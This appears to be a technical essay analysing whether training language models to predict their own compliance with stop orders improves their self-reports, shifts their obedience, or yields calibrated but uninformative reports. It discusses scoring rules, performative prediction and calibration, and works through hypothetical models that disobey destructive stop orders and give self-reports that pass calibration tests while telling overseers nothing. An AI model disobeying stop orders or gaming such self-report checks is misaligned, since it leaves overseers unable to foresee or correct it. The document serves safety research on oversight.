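# Training language models to predict their own deference: better reports, changed behaviour or empty calibration

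## The question and three ways a model's predictions can come to match its behaviour

Self-prediction training adjusts a language model until its answers about its own behaviour match how it behaves. A language model is a program that writes text a word or so at a time. Many now also run commands, edit files and work through long tasks with little supervision, so anyone who gives one a task has reason to ask whether it will stop on request. Deference here means accepting correction, a stop order or shutdown from an authorised person. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured something different: how often various models abandon a correct answer to an exam question when a user pushes back. A model that does this constantly is pliable without being deferential, because it yields to anyone who objects, and on a matter of fact rather than on whether to stop or redirect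 its work.

A tester can find out how deferential a model is by asking it or by observing it. The tester might ask, "If someone ordered you to stop here, would you?" The model's answer, which may be a yes or no or a probability, is its report. To observe the model's behaviour, the tester gives it a task, sends the stop order halfway through and watches what happens. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same situation can end differently on different runs. Testers therefore repeat it many times and record a rate. A model that stops in 60 runs out of 100 has a measured behaviour of 60%, whatever it reported.

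A model's description of its behaviour need not match what it does. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trace the gap to ordinary training, which scores each answer by itself, so a model can learn to give a plausible description of itself that doesn't predict its behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It answered that it would not respond to them, but then complied with a request for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training can even improve a model's behaviour while making its reports worse. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), further training raised a model's compliance with a set of constraints on ingredients from 4% to 90%, while its score for stating those constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

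A model's report of its own behaviour is more useful when that behaviour is hard to test. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict small properties of their own answers, such as the second character, and they grant that for tasks of that size one could simply run the model instead. Stop orders are harder to test. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks with many tools are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. Testers cannot convincingly stage several hundred stop orders that each wipe out a week of work, so it is tempting to ask the model what it would do. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) recommends asking during and after training, as a complement to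 behavioural tests, but warns against treating the answers as sufficient for oversight.

### How training brings reports and behaviour together

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on more examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give, called the label. For each example, it shifts the weights slightly to make the label more probable.

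Binder and colleagues took their labels from the model's own behaviour. They gave it a business question, such as whether to raise prices, and noted which option it picked. A second prompt then quoted the question and asked whether the model had picked the more wealth-seeking option, with its earlier choice determining the correct answer. They did this for about 30,000 examples. Each label is based on what the model did, so the procedure teaches accuracy whether the behaviour was good or bad. The same method is easy to apply to deference by sending the model a stop order, noting whether it stopped, and using that result as the label for a question about whether it would stop.

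Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical score, the reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so it needs no labelled answers. Pres and colleagues have the model describe how it handles a class of requests and respond to one request of that class, in separate conversations so that it can't see one text while writing the other. The reward measures how well the description fits the response, so it can rise when either one changes to suit the other. The team ran the method three ways, updating only the descriptions, only the behaviour, and both at once.

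With either method, the model may merely memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on held-out situations, which they keep out of training. Binder and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on six others. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then answer the same question about lists of animals. Pres and colleagues withheld two whole categories of request, hate speech and vulnerable audiences. Even on held-out situations, a predictor can score well by always guessing the most common answer. If a model that continues number sequences gives an even number 80% of the time, a predictor that always guesses "even" is right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues count self-prediction that does no better than this as a failure.

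The same weights produce a model's reports and its behaviour, so training aimed at one can change the other. Binder and colleagues noticed that Llama 70B behaved slightly differently after it had learned to predict itself. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and saw a larger change. The models learned to predict themselves, though only narrowly, and a trained model's predictions partly described its behaviour before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, also describe behaviour drifting during training. They added a penalty for departing from the original behaviour, which reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

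### Two kinds of stop order

Suppose a model receives two kinds of stop order equally often. Stopping does no harm when the order is routine (kind A), but destroys unfinished work when it is kind B. Over many runs, the model obeys kind A 100% of the time and kind B 60% of the time. When asked in advance how likely it is to obey, it reports 95% for both. That is slightly too low for the routine orders and far too high for the destructive ones, and only the second error could hurt somebody.

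Its developers now train it until reports and behaviour agree. They can end up in any of three places.

| | Reports (A, B) | Behaviour (A, B) | Average report | Average behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95%, 95% | 100%, 60% | 95% | 80% |
| Better reports | 100%, 60% | 100%, 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Changed behaviour | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Uninformative reports | 80%, 80% | 100%, 60% | 80% | 80% |

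The obvious test compares the average report with the average behaviour over a large batch of stop orders. The two differ by 15 points for the untrained model and match in every row after training. They also match on a held-out batch, provided the two kinds of stop order are still equally common. Splitting the batch by kind reveals the uninformative reports, which are off by 20 points on each kind, but not the changed behaviour, because there the reports are correct for both kinds. To detect that change, a tester has to measure the behaviour again after training and compare it with the earlier figures.

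How much the difference matters depends on who is relying on the report. An operator who wants to leave the model working overnight may have little besides its reports to go on. If training has produced better reports, the operator learns that four in ten destructive stop orders will fail. The model is no more deferential than before, so the operator benefits only by acting on the warning, such as by making the model save its work every few minutes so that fewer stop orders destroy work, or by installing a cut-off that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

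If training has changed the behaviour, the operator can rely on the reported 95%, and on average the model defers more than before. But nobody chose this change. Obedience to destructive orders rose from 60% to 95%, while obedience to routine ones fell from 100% to 95%, so one routine stop order in twenty now fails where none did before. Any safety tests run before training measured a model that behaved differently. The improvement was also luck, because it depended on the number the model happened to report. If the model had reported 50% for both kinds of order, the same shift towards its reports would have halved its obedience to routine orders, and the reports would have been just as accurate. Pres and colleagues added a second reward that penalises needless refusals to guard against an extreme case, in which a model says it will refuse every request and then does, and so is perfectly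 consistent.

The changed behaviour is an instance of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because somebody made it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, credits the term to the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated it with an invented bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. The belief has to be false at the start, as the 95% was for both kinds of order. Merton also noted that the prophet will point to the outcome as proof that he was right all along. An evaluator who finds 95% reported and 95% measured, and concludes that the model knew itself, makes the same mistake.

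Merton thought the pattern peculiar to human affairs, since forecasts of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. In this one respect, a language model in self-prediction training is more like the depositors than the comet, because predictions can change its behaviour. A change counts as a self-fulfilling shift only if behaviour moves toward the trained prediction and training on that prediction is the cause. In a footnote, Merton describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the forecast fails. Training on a report could in principle do the same.

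Uninformative reports leave the operator in the worst position. The reported 80% is correct on average, but an operator who plans for one failure in five will get two in five on the orders that destroy work and none on the rest. The figure also holds only for the mix of orders that produced it. If nine in ten overnight orders are destructive, the model will obey 64% of all the overnight orders while still reporting 80%. Training has not made the reports more accurate case by case. They were off by 5 points for kind A and 35 for kind B before training, an average of 20, and they are still off by an average of 20 afterwards. The reports lack resolution, the ability to separate situations in which the model defers often from those in which it defers rarely.

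This outcome also occurs in practice. When Pres and colleagues rewarded plain consistency, their models would often collapse toward reporting a single principle, "be safe", for every situation. Such a report may well be accurate by the model's own idea of safety, but it doesn't help a reader predict when the model will refuse. Blandfort and Pawar's scoring method detects the numerical version, in which a model predicts the same rate for every situation. It measures whether predicted rates rise and fall with measured rates across situations, so a constant prediction scores zero. The method would not detect the changed behaviour, because a model that obeys both kinds of order 95% of the time leaves no differences to predict, and Blandfort and Pawar drop cases where behaviour is nearly constant.

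The problem with the test of average agreement is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Here the goal is for an operator to be able to foresee what the model will do, and the proxy is agreement between the model's reports and its behaviour. Close agreement is fair evidence that the reports carry information if nobody has trained the model for agreement. Training for agreement weakens that evidence, because it can produce agreement in easier ways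 than by making the reports more informative.

Two of their examples closely fit the stop orders. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching anyone anything, and a model that reports 80% for everything is in roughly the same position. A planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills has to remember that the windmills will change the wind. Developers who train on a model's predictions of its own deference have the same problem, except that the model's behaviour may shift toward its predictions and make them look better than they were.

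## What the training objective rewards

Whether training improves the reports or changes the behaviour depends partly on how it scores agreement between the two. For the destructive stop order (kind B), let p be the language model's reported probability of obeying and q its actual probability of obeying. At the start, p = 0.95 and q = 0.6. The same weights produce both, so a training step can change either one.

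Each training step adjusts the weights to raise the training objective if it is a reward, or to lower it if it is a loss. The objective's slope in q is the rate at which it changes when q rises slightly and p stays fixed. Its slope in p is the rate at which it changes when p rises slightly and q stays fixed. Training pushes each number in the direction that improves the objective, and pushes harder when the slope is steeper.

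### Rewarding a match between report and act

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it would stop, give it the stop order in a separate conversation, and pay a reward of 1 if the answer and the act agree and 0 if they don't. The answer is a yes or no, so p here is the share of runs in which the model says yes. Answer and act agree when the model says yes and obeys, which has probability pq, or says no and disobeys, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected reward is therefore

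pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

or 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59 at the start. Its slope in p is 2q − 1, which is 0.2, and its slope in q is 2p − 1, which is 0.9. Both are positive, so training raises both numbers until the model always says yes and always obeys.

This reward does not favour accurate reports even when the model's behaviour does not change. If the model kept obeying 60% of the time, saying yes in 60% of runs would give an average reward of 0.52, while the best strategy, always saying yes, would give 0.6.

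Training also changes the two numbers at very different speeds. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the scores, but when a probability is already close to 0 or 1, changing the score hardly changes the probability. The conversion factor is p(1 − p) = 0.0475 for the report, p, and q(1 − q) = 0.24 for the behaviour, q. This factor applies twice, first in working out how far to move the score and again when the new score becomes a probability. A small step therefore changes p in proportion to 0.2 × 0.0475², about 0.00045, and q in proportion to 0.9 × 0.24², about 0.052, so obedience rises roughly 115 times as fast as the report. The report moves slowly because a model that says "no" in one run out of twenty gives the training very few examples of "no" to compare with "yes".

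The difference in speed matters more if the model starts out obeying only 30% of the time. The slope in p is then −0.4 and the slope in q is still 0.9, so either lowering the report or raising obedience would improve the reward. Obedience changes faster, and by the time it passes 50%, the report has fallen only from 95% to 94.8%. The slope in p then turns positive, and both numbers climb to 1. If the two sets of scores move with equal step sizes, the result depends on whether p + q starts above 1. With a starting report of 95%, any starting obedience above 5% ends in full obedience, while a model that starts out obeying 3% of the time ends up saying no and never stopping.

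Pres and colleagues use reinforcement learning of this form, but with a graded score instead of 0 or 1. Their update has one term for the report and one for the behaviour. Leaving out the behaviour term removes the slope of 0.9, but the report and the behaviour still share weights.

### Scoring a probability against the act

Forecasters avoid the flat yes by stating a probability and scoring it with a rule that punishes overconfidence. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Suppose the model states p as a number, receives the stop order, and incurs a loss of (1 − p)² if it obeys and p² if it does not. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected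 loss into two parts. In the notation used here, it equals

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the squared error of the report, and q(1 − q) is the variance of the act, which is largest when the model obeys half the time and zero when it always or never obeys.

| | Report p | Obedience q | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1225 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
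| Honest report, same behaviour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Same report, always obeys | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Never obeys and reports it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weather forecaster can change only the error term of her loss, because her forecast doesn't affect the weather. If the chance of rain is 60%, her expected loss is smallest when she reports 60%. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best in expectation by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Boeken and colleagues trace the assumption behind such rules to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who supposed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. A model forecasting its own obedience breaks that assumption because it also controls the outcome. It can lower its expected loss from 0.3625 to 0.24 by reporting honestly, or almost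 to zero by always obeying.

The slope in q is 1 − 2p, whatever q is. At p = 0.95, the loss is 0.0025 on a run in which the model obeys and 0.9025 on a run in which it disobeys, a difference of 0.9 however often the model currently obeys. The objective therefore rewards more obedience when the report is above 50% and less obedience when it is below. A model that obeys 30% of the time and reports 30% is under pressure to stop obeying entirely. This pressure changes behaviour only if training uses the score to update how the model acts, as reinforcement learning does.

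The report's slope, 2(p − q), pulls it toward the current rate of obedience. If both numbers move equally fast, the report falls from 95% to about 85%, where it meets the rising rate of obedience, and then follows it to 100%. A developer who looked at the reports early in training would see them falling and might conclude that the model was learning to describe itself. The two numbers balance at exactly 50% each, but the smallest disturbance sends both to 0% or 100%.

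People respond to these incentives too. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) considers a worker paid to photograph a place, who must say the day before how likely she is to work in the daytime or at night. She prefers daytime if it is sunny (a 70% chance) and night if it rains (10%), and has no preference if it is cloudy (20%). With no payment for accuracy, she could flip a coin on cloudy days and work in the daytime 80% of the time. If a strictly proper scoring rule pays her up to 5 units, her best plan is to declare 90% and also work in the daytime when it is cloudy. If it pays up to 10, she declares 100% and works in the daytime whatever the weather, even though on a rainy day she gives up the 8 units that working at night is worth to her. Her declaration is accurate in each case. The paper proves that strictly proper rules always lead to declarations of this kind,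 which the worker then has every incentive to carry out. The intuition is that a more concentrated declaration earns a larger reward.

The worker's own preferences limit how far her behaviour shifts, and something similar can limit the shift in a model's. This can be represented by adding a penalty of λ(q − 0.6)² to the expected Brier loss, where q is the obedience rate and 0.6 is its original value. With λ = 5 the loss is lowest when report and obedience are both 62.5%, and with λ = 2 when both are 70%. At λ = 1.25 or below, both go to 100%. Even a heavy penalty allows a small shift, because at q = 0.6 the penalty's slope is zero while the expected Brier loss still falls as q rises.

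### Scoring the gap between report and measured rate

One remedy is to drop the term q(1 − q), which causes the problem. A tester can run the stop order many times, measure the rate of obedience, and use the squared gap (p − q)² as the loss. An accurate report then gives zero loss at any level of obedience. The slopes of the loss are 2(p − q) in p and −2(p − q) in q, or 0.7 and −0.7 at the start. Both are zero wherever p = q, so training can settle at any such point, including 60% for both (better reports) and 95% for both (changed behaviour).

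The value at which p and q meet depends on which moves more easily during training. If they move equally fast, they meet halfway, at 77.5%. If both come out of a softmax, a confident report moves slowly and they meet at about 90%. Updating only the report would give 60%. The same objective can thus produce a better report, more obedience, or some of each, and because it ends at zero in every case, its final value can't be used to tell these outcomes apart. Training can also lower obedience. On the routine orders of kind A, where the model reports 95% and obeys 100% of the time, equal speeds bring both to 97.5%, so the model no longer obeys one routine order in forty.

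A measured rate is also never exact. If the tester runs the order n times and compares the report with the observed share s, the expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n. With one run this is the Brier score again. With ten runs, the second term, which rewards predictability, is a tenth as large. Boeken and colleagues remove this term by subtracting an estimate of it, s(1 − s)/(n − 1). Two runs are enough for the correction to be right on average, though the estimate is then very noisy. They prove that the expected corrected score is lowest only at correct forecasts. The proof does not establish which correct forecast the training will reach, and they note that a correct forecast can come with an undesirable outcome.

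### Training on a fixed record

Fine-tuning on a record of the model's past behaviour seems to avoid the problem. Suppose the record holds 100 runs of the destructive order, 60 obeyed and 40 not, and the model learns to answer yes or no to match them. The usual loss in training language models is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is a strictly proper scoring rule. The record cannot change, so McCarthy's assumption holds and the loss is lowest at p = 0.6. The loss does not depend on q, so nothing rewards a change in behaviour.

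Behaviour can still change through the shared weights. Suppose that each point training takes off the report also takes 0.2 points off obedience. The 0.2 is invented, and the loss fixes neither its size nor its sign. Training lowers the report by 35 points, from 95% to 60%, and obedience falls by 7, from 60% to 53%, so the report is now 7 points too high. The correction was honest, and it made the model less deferential. This is drift, but not a self-fulfilling shift, because obedience has moved away from the trained prediction of 60%. With a coupling of −0.2, obedience would have risen to 67%. Blandfort and Pawar call this difficulty a fixed-point problem.

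The natural response is to measure again and retrain. The new record shows 53% obedience, so the report falls to 53% and obedience to 51.6%. Each round closes four-fifths of the remaining gap between report and obedience, and both settle at 51.25%. With a coupling of 1.2, the same procedure fails. Correcting the report to 60% lowers obedience to 18%, and correcting it again to 18% lowers obedience to zero.

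### Performative prediction

This is a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the thing it predicts. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which opens with the example of a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. The paper lets the source depend on the predictor in use, so a predictor can be good in two different senses.

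A performatively stable predictor fits the data that arise while it is in use at least as well as any other predictor would, so retraining it on those data would change nothing. A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that arise from its own use. Only the search for an optimum therefore rewards a predictor for lowering its loss by changing the outcomes.

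A biased coin illustrates the difference. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each point the forecast adds above 50% raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast, which matches the chance it produces, is 62.5%. The forecast with the lowest squared loss is 66.7%, which produces a coin that lands heads 63.3% of the time. It overstates the chance because a higher forecast makes the coin more biased and so slightly easier to predict. In general, if the chance of heads is μ above one half under a 50% forecast, and rises by ε points for each point added to the forecast, the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) above one half and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) above it. The two are equal only when ε is zero.

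The more a report influences behaviour, the less accurate the best-scoring report becomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter forecasters from manipulating events in this way, and constructs a simple class of rules that does. One formula in the paper moves the true probability a fraction α of the way toward the forecast. For the destructive stop order with α = 0.4, an honest report of 60% leaves obedience at 60% and has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. A report of 80% raises obedience to 68% and lowers the expected loss to 0.232. This is the best-scoring report, though it is 12 points too high. From α = 0.5 upward, the best-scoring report is 100%.

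Choosing a different proper rule does not solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only honest forecast scores worse than some dishonest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and randomly drawn influence, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.10. For yes-or-no events, some rules can keep the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence is bounded, but they are impractical because they must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others.

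Repeated retraining avoids this incentive, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how far the data shift for a given change in the predictor, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β bounds how quickly its gradient changes. For a squared loss on a single number, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. That is why retraining settled with a coupling of 0.2 and diverged with one of 1.2. They also give examples in which retraining never settles when any one of these conditions is dropped. In the simplest, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. The same would happen with a model that disobeyed exactly those orders it had learned to say it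 would obey.

Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecasts of a bank run affect whether depositors panic, much as in Merton's story. With the influence they assume, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling. If the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the last one produced, any starting forecast above 60% leads to 90% and any below it leads to 10%. The newspaper is honest in both cases, but depositors are far better off at 10%. Similarly, a model's first reports about its deference could determine how obedient it becomes, even if the retraining is careful and honest.

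*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) goes further and gives a self-fulfilling example in which methods that look for stable points converge to the worst possible value of the performative loss. Chan's formula gives a similar case. If the model initially obeys 50% of the time and α is 0.7, retraining settles on a report of 50% and obedience of 50%, with a loss of 0.25, the highest that any report produces. Reporting 100% raises obedience to 85% and cuts the loss to 0.15. The stable point is therefore the worst result for anyone trying to minimise the loss, but its report matches the model's behaviour exactly, while the better-scoring report is 15 points too high. An operator might still choose 85% obedience because more stop orders work, but that is a preference about behaviour, not accuracy.

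### What the two numbers leave out

The calculations treat p and q as if training could set them directly, apart from the softmax. Real models have billions of weights, and the convergence result of Perdomo and colleagues needs a loss whose curvature never drops below a positive minimum, which neural networks do not generally provide. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) deals with this by making the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights, then looks for stable points by repeated retraining. Assuming a constant coupling between report and behaviour is a bigger simplification, because in a language model the coupling could differ between prompts, change sign or fade during training, and it can only be determined by measurement.

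The calculation for fixed labels also assumes that a model learns the label as a bare fact, so a model trained to report 60% goes on reporting 60% while its obedience drifts to 53%. But in a narrow setting where each model learned a single task, Guo and colleagues found that models trained on fixed explanations gave explanations that fitted their current behaviour better than the training labels did. This might happen if a model worked out its report from whatever produces its behaviour, so that the two changed together. The calculation cannot represent this because it treats report and behaviour as two independent numbers joined by a coupling.

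These calculations include only one kind of stop order, so a report that equals the rate of obedience is as informative as a report can be. If a tester pools routine and destructive orders and measures a combined rate of 80%, reporting 80% for both is uninformative but already has a squared gap of zero, so the objective does not move the two reports apart.

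## How a calibrated report can carry no information

A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be right in the long run, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A model that reports 80% for every stop order has the same defect. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, one of which, resolution, measures this defect.

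### Murphy's decomposition

To apply the method to stop orders, a tester groups the runs by the probability that the model reported. For each group, let w be its share of all runs, p the reported probability and q the rate at which the model obeyed. Let m be the rate of obedience over all runs. The average Brier score is then

Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − m)² + m(1 − m),

where each sum runs over the groups. The terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order, and a low total is good. "Reliability" is a confusing name, because the term measures error and is zero when the reports are perfectly calibrated. Resolution is zero when the model obeys equally often in every group, and also when every run falls into one group because the model always reports the same number. Uncertainty depends only on the behaviour. It is the score of a forecaster who reports m every time.

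| | Reports (A, B) | Behaviour (A, B) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95%, 95% | 100%, 60% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| Uninformative reports | 80%, 80% | 100%, 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Better reports | 100%, 60% | 100%, 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Changed behaviour | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
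| Always defers and says so | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the report from 95% to 80% removes all the calibration error, but the operator learns nothing about either kind of order. Reports of 100% and 60% are equally well calibrated and score better only because they have resolution. The remaining 0.12 comes from randomness in how the model treats destructive orders, so without a change in behaviour, no report can score lower unless the model can foresee how individual runs will go. A change in behaviour can lower the uncertainty term, so a model that always defers gets a perfect score with zero resolution.

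Suppose a failed stop order costs the operator 10 units, and a separate cut-off that always works costs 1.5 units for each order it covers. An operator who believes the report of 95% expects to lose 0.5 units per order and skips the cut-off, but loses 2 because the model complies only 80% of the time. An operator who reads 80% expects to lose 2, so pays for the cut-off on every order and spends 1.5. If the reports are instead 60% for destructive orders and 100% for the rest, the operator pays for the cut-off only on the destructive half and spends 0.75 on average. So calibration saves 0.5 units per order, and resolution saves another 0.75.

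Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a general version of the saving from calibration. If reports are calibrated and the operator always takes the best action for the stated probability, no other fixed rule for responding to the reported numbers would have done better in hindsight. Calibrated reports are therefore safe to act on even when uninformative, though the operator may still pay for a cut-off that half the orders don't need.

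An operator who keeps a record of past orders can repair poor calibration, but not poor resolution. If the model reported 20% for routine orders and 30% for destructive ones, its Brier score would be a poor 0.485. But the operator would soon learn from the record that "20%" means 100% and "30%" means 60%, and could translate. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that this works without hindsight and for any sequence of events. Replacing each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by the full calibration error. If the model always reported 80%, the operator could translate that only into another constant, which still wouldn't distinguish routine orders from destructive ones.

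The decomposition can overstate resolution when reports rarely repeat. If a model gives a slightly different number near 80% on every run, each group contains one run and has a rate of 0 or 1, so resolution reaches its maximum of 0.16 even though the extra digits mean nothing. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, note that the ordinary definition of calibration is meaningless when no forecast repeats, and restrict forecasts to a fixed list of values. A tester can do the same by rounding reports to the nearest ten per cent before grouping them.

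Foster and Hart extend Murphy's split from squared error to every proper scoring rule, and they show that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule. But which forecaster has better resolution can depend on the rule. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under a different proper rule. This cannot happen if one forecaster's groups subdivide the other's, so calibrated reports of 100% and 60% beat a constant 80% under any strictly proper rule.

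### Four routes to a good score

If a model cannot tell the orders apart, the best it can do is report the average. When the question mentions "a stop order" without saying whether there is unsaved work, 80% is the right answer and the question is at fault. But a model can also settle on the average when the question does contain the difference, because the penalty for ignoring it is so small. Here the penalty is 0.04. If the model obeyed destructive orders 90% of the time instead of 60%, the penalty would be 0.0025, and training would give the model almost no incentive to distinguish the orders. An operator might still care a great deal about the one destructive order in ten that the model disobeys.

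In a stricter test, Binder and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and compared the model's predictions with the spread of its actual answers. If a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". A model that gave the same prediction for every prompt would fail this test if the correct predictions differed between prompts.

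A model can also report what AI assistants in general do. This is harder to notice because such reports can still distinguish between situations. Suppose two models always obey routine orders, but one obeys destructive orders 60% of the time and the other 80%. Both report the average, 100% for routine orders and 70% for destructive ones. If half the orders are destructive, their Brier scores are 0.125 and 0.085, against 0.12 and 0.08 for perfectly accurate reports. If a tester pools the two models' results, the reports are perfectly calibrated and have positive resolution, but they don't help an operator decide which of the two models to leave running overnight. Training text is full of descriptions of how AI assistants behave, so a model can learn to give such reports without any access to its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar find that current models' reports are mostly of this kind.

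Making the behaviour easy to predict lowers the Brier score much further than improving the reports does, and behaviour can be predictable without being uniform. A model that always obeyed routine orders, never obeyed destructive ones and reported exactly that would have a Brier score of zero. If the two kinds of order were equally common, its resolution would be 0.25, the highest possible, so even high resolution does not prove that training improved the reports without changing the behaviour.

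Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb", which makes its refusals easy to predict. They observe that this would be a poor policy, but an accurate description of it would still help a monitor. The danger in training for agreement between reports and behaviour is that the model adopts a crude rule because it is easy to describe. Binder and colleagues considered whether their training had simply made the models more predictable. They resampled the prompts so that the trained and untrained models' answers had similar entropy, a measure of how widely outcomes are spread, and their results held.

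A model can also make a report of 80% true by deciding at random, obeying each order with a probability of 0.8 whatever the order would destroy. Its reliability and resolution are both zero and its Brier score is 0.16, the same as for uninformative reports with unchanged behaviour. Splitting the runs by kind finds no error here, because the model obeys both kinds 80% of the time. No report could be more informative, because nothing about the situation affects whether the model obeys. The model now disobeys one routine order in five, although it obeyed all of them before.

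Language models can learn to act at a set rate. Pres and colleagues trained a model to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with a hidden bias between 0.1 and 0.9, and then to state those biases. The reports carried information because the biases differed from coin to coin. A model that obeyed every stop order with the same probability could report that probability perfectly, but the report would not help the operator predict which orders will fail. Training the model to reduce the gap between the reported and measured rates does nothing to discourage this.

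None of these routes requires the model to withhold a better answer, though a model that did so on purpose could produce the same constant reports.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature. Each day the forecaster sees the past weather and announces a chance of rain, and Nature decides whether it rains. The forecaster wins if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and so on.

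If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary who knows the rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. The adversary can't do this if the forecaster draws each forecast at random from a suitable set of probabilities, because the adversary has to choose the weather without knowing which number will come up. Foster and Vohra showed that some random rule makes the calibration error as small as desired with high probability, whatever the sequence of weather.

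Their 2011 survey gives a short proof. Each day, for a fixed number of days, the forecaster chooses a probability of rain from a finite list, such as 0%, 1%, 2%, ..., 100%. If Nature had to reveal its plan first, including any randomness in it, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day and announce the nearest number on the list, which would make the calibration error small. By the minimax theorem, going second gives no advantage in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that does equally well without seeing Nature's plan.

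The result implies that good calibration over a long series of stop orders is not, by itself, evidence that a model knows anything about its own dispositions. It does not imply that trained models use such a strategy. The strategy depends on feedback about each outcome before the next forecast, and a model with frozen weights that answers each question in a fresh conversation gets none. A model does get feedback during training, but it hardly needs Foster and Vohra's construction then, because a constant forecast of 80% passes the calibration test if the mix of orders stays the same. The theorem matters in the harder case where the mix keeps changing or someone chooses the orders to make the forecasts fail.

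The randomness is also in a different place. Foster and Vohra's forecaster randomises her forecast and has no control over the weather, whereas a model that tosses a coin to decide whether to obey randomises the event itself. And the theorem requires that the day's weather not depend on the announced forecast. If a model gives its report and then receives the stop order in the same conversation, the report can affect what it does, so the guarantee no longer applies.

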